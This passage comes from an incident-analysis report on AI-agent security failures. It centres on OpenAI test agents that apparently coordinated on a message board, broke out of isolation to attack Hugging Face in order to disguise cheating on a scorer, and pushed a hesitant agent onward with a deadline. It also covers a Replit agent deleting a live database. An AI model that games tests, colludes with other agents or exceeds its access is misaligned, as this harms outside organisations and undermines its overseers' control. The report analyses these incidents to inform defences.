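| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and makes its role public |

The alert came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. The people in charge of the response on 5 July removed exposed credentials, closed a known gap and then restarted the tests. They didn't know about the message board, although colleagues had seen messages on it in May. No access limit would have corrected this failure to pass on information.

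Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without OpenAI's help. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

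No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the cause was misalignment. At OpenAI's request, the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' activity between 7 and 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. By then, the agents could produce the test's answers without solving its problems. Forlini reports that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI says its version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the attack gained them nothing.

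The circumstances also fit the idea that an agent comes under pressure when it can't reach its goal by permitted means. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One paused for that reason, until another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A company that uses one agent to check another would want the second agent to support such doubts.

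OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had the missing control but had switched it off for the test. However, this is the company's own assessment, made after it knew what to look for.

Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models on 30 July. Isolation was weaker in these tests than in OpenAI's, because tests meant to be offline had a live internet connection and the models didn't have to break out. The people who set up the tests had also made an error. The four causes don't cover such errors, because they concern only the agent, its user and outsiders.

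Other laboratory tests have led to smaller incidents. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with live internet access. A laboratory's agent also gained access to a Medicare portal in June 2026.

### The cases compared

| Incident | Cause | Ordinary control that was missing | Control that was in place but failed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens | Stolen access | Limits on where tokens work and what they can export | Token checks, which accepted stolen tokens | Salesloft; Cloudflare learned from Salesforce and Salesloft |
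| Replit database | Error or misalignment | Separate live database | A freeze that existed only as an instruction | The user |
| Espionage with Claude | Dishonest principal | Proof that the targets had agreed to a test | Training to refuse harmful requests | Anthropic |
| Gym booking | Misalignment | Checks in the booking system on every change | The gym's limit on advance bookings | ABC News reported it; the Directorate doesn't say who noticed first |
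| Hugging Face | Misalignment | A package service with no route to the internet | Isolation of the test environment | Hugging Face, before OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests | Error in setting up the tests, then the models' actions | Disconnection from the internet | Instructions that described an offline exercise | Anthropic |

In the Replit case and in Anthropic's tests, the control that failed was an instruction to the model. The Drift and Hugging Face cases involved proper technical controls, but each had a gap that its owner didn't know about or hadn't closed.

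Logs were more useful for finding out what had happened than for stopping it. Neither Cloudflare nor OpenAI had been watching closely enough to stop the damage. Cloudflare later reconstructed the thief's steps from the remaining logs, even though he had deleted the record of his export from its Salesforce account. OpenAI could later date the agents' first message to 12 May.

### Would ordinary access limits and isolation have been enough?

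In five of the six cases in the table, a control would probably have prevented at least the main harm. Address restrictions would have stopped the thief at Cloudflare as they did at Okta. With a separate test database, the Replit agent could have deleted only test data. The gym's system could have enforced the gym's own rules. A test environment with no direct or indirect internet connection would have kept the agents at both laboratories away from other organisations.

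The espionage campaign is the exception because the group chose the agent's instructions and tools, so limits on the agent's access would have had to come from Anthropic. The targets could still protect themselves with ordinary measures such as patching and strong authentication, which may have defeated some of the attempts.

The evidence for these five answers is uneven. Only the control recommended in the Drift case was tested against the same thief, at Okta, where it held. The other four answers rest on imagining what would have happened if the control had been in place, and it is always easy to name a control after an accident. Agents may also look for another route when one closes. The agents were back on the internet almost as soon as OpenAI finished rebuilding its package service. "No route to the internet" is a sound requirement, but OpenAI thought it had largely met it.

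A company therefore has to test a boundary before relying on it. Before connecting the supplier-payment agent to anything important, it could use an ordinary program, without an AI model, to try to reach the internet, the payroll files and the live supplier records from the agent's environment. This test would have exposed the connection in Anthropic's tests and the shared database at Replit. It might not have exposed the weaknesses at OpenAI, where the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service.

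Companies also leave out these controls for reasons that won't disappear. Address restrictions take work, and OpenAI said in July that its stricter controls slowed its research. Some of the people who skipped a precaution surely knew about it and decided the risk was worth taking.

Access limits would have done little to shorten the delays in warning the people affected. Cloudflare warned its customers 21 days after the break-in and ten days after learning of it. It spent some of that time finding out whose data the thief had taken. A company could shorten that search by knowing in advance which customer secrets each connected system holds.

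### How far the sample can be trusted

Six cases are too few for percentages and aren't a random sample. They come mostly from companies that chose to publish, or had to because someone else had already done so. In August 2025, Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the Drift thefts might have affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). By September, The Hacker News (2025) counted only 22 that had confirmed they were affected, or about 3%. Some of the others may have lost nothing, but outsiders can't tell which.

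Figures can also become more definite as others repeat them. Google had described the organisations as potentially affected, but Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* says that the attackers compromised the applications of more than 700 organisations. Okta's own experience contradicts this stronger claim, because Okta used Drift and blocked the attackers.

Surveys by security companies need at least as much caution. SailPoint's finding that very few enterprises had identity controls designed for agents may be true, but SailPoint sells such controls and so has a reason to define them narrowly. Respondents also report only what they know and are willing to admit. Until 23 August, for example, Cloudflare could have truthfully answered that it knew of no breach through Drift.

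First accounts are often incomplete, even when the company is trying to be open. Google initially linked the Drift thefts only to Salesforce, then found two days later that the thief had also read some companies' email. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI gave the same explanation at the time. Work by METR and Redwood changed that explanation a month later. A remedy chosen in July might have focused on hiding the answers, which the agents no longer needed.

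The independent evidence on OpenAI is also limited. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but their review covered only one week in July. The account of the warning signs in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI. Forlini adds that the company didn't publish the agents' exact instructions, which might have affected how persistent the agents were. The evidence on the gym booking is even more limited. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) repeats the Directorate's notice, which relies on ABC News, so all three are one account.

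Incident reports also leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. If one company lost its data after connecting an agent to a live database in July 2025, the risk was much lower if 10,000 companies had done the same than if ten had. AISI's tests are unusual because the total number of runs is known. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. That figure is useful for planning similar tests, but it isn't the rate to expect from an agent paying invoices.

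These cases support buying access limits, isolation and backups first, because the lack of them caused so much damage. None of the cases involved a company's agent paying the wrong supplier, so they offer little evidence on how often a doctored invoice succeeds or how well a manager's approval prevents a false payment.
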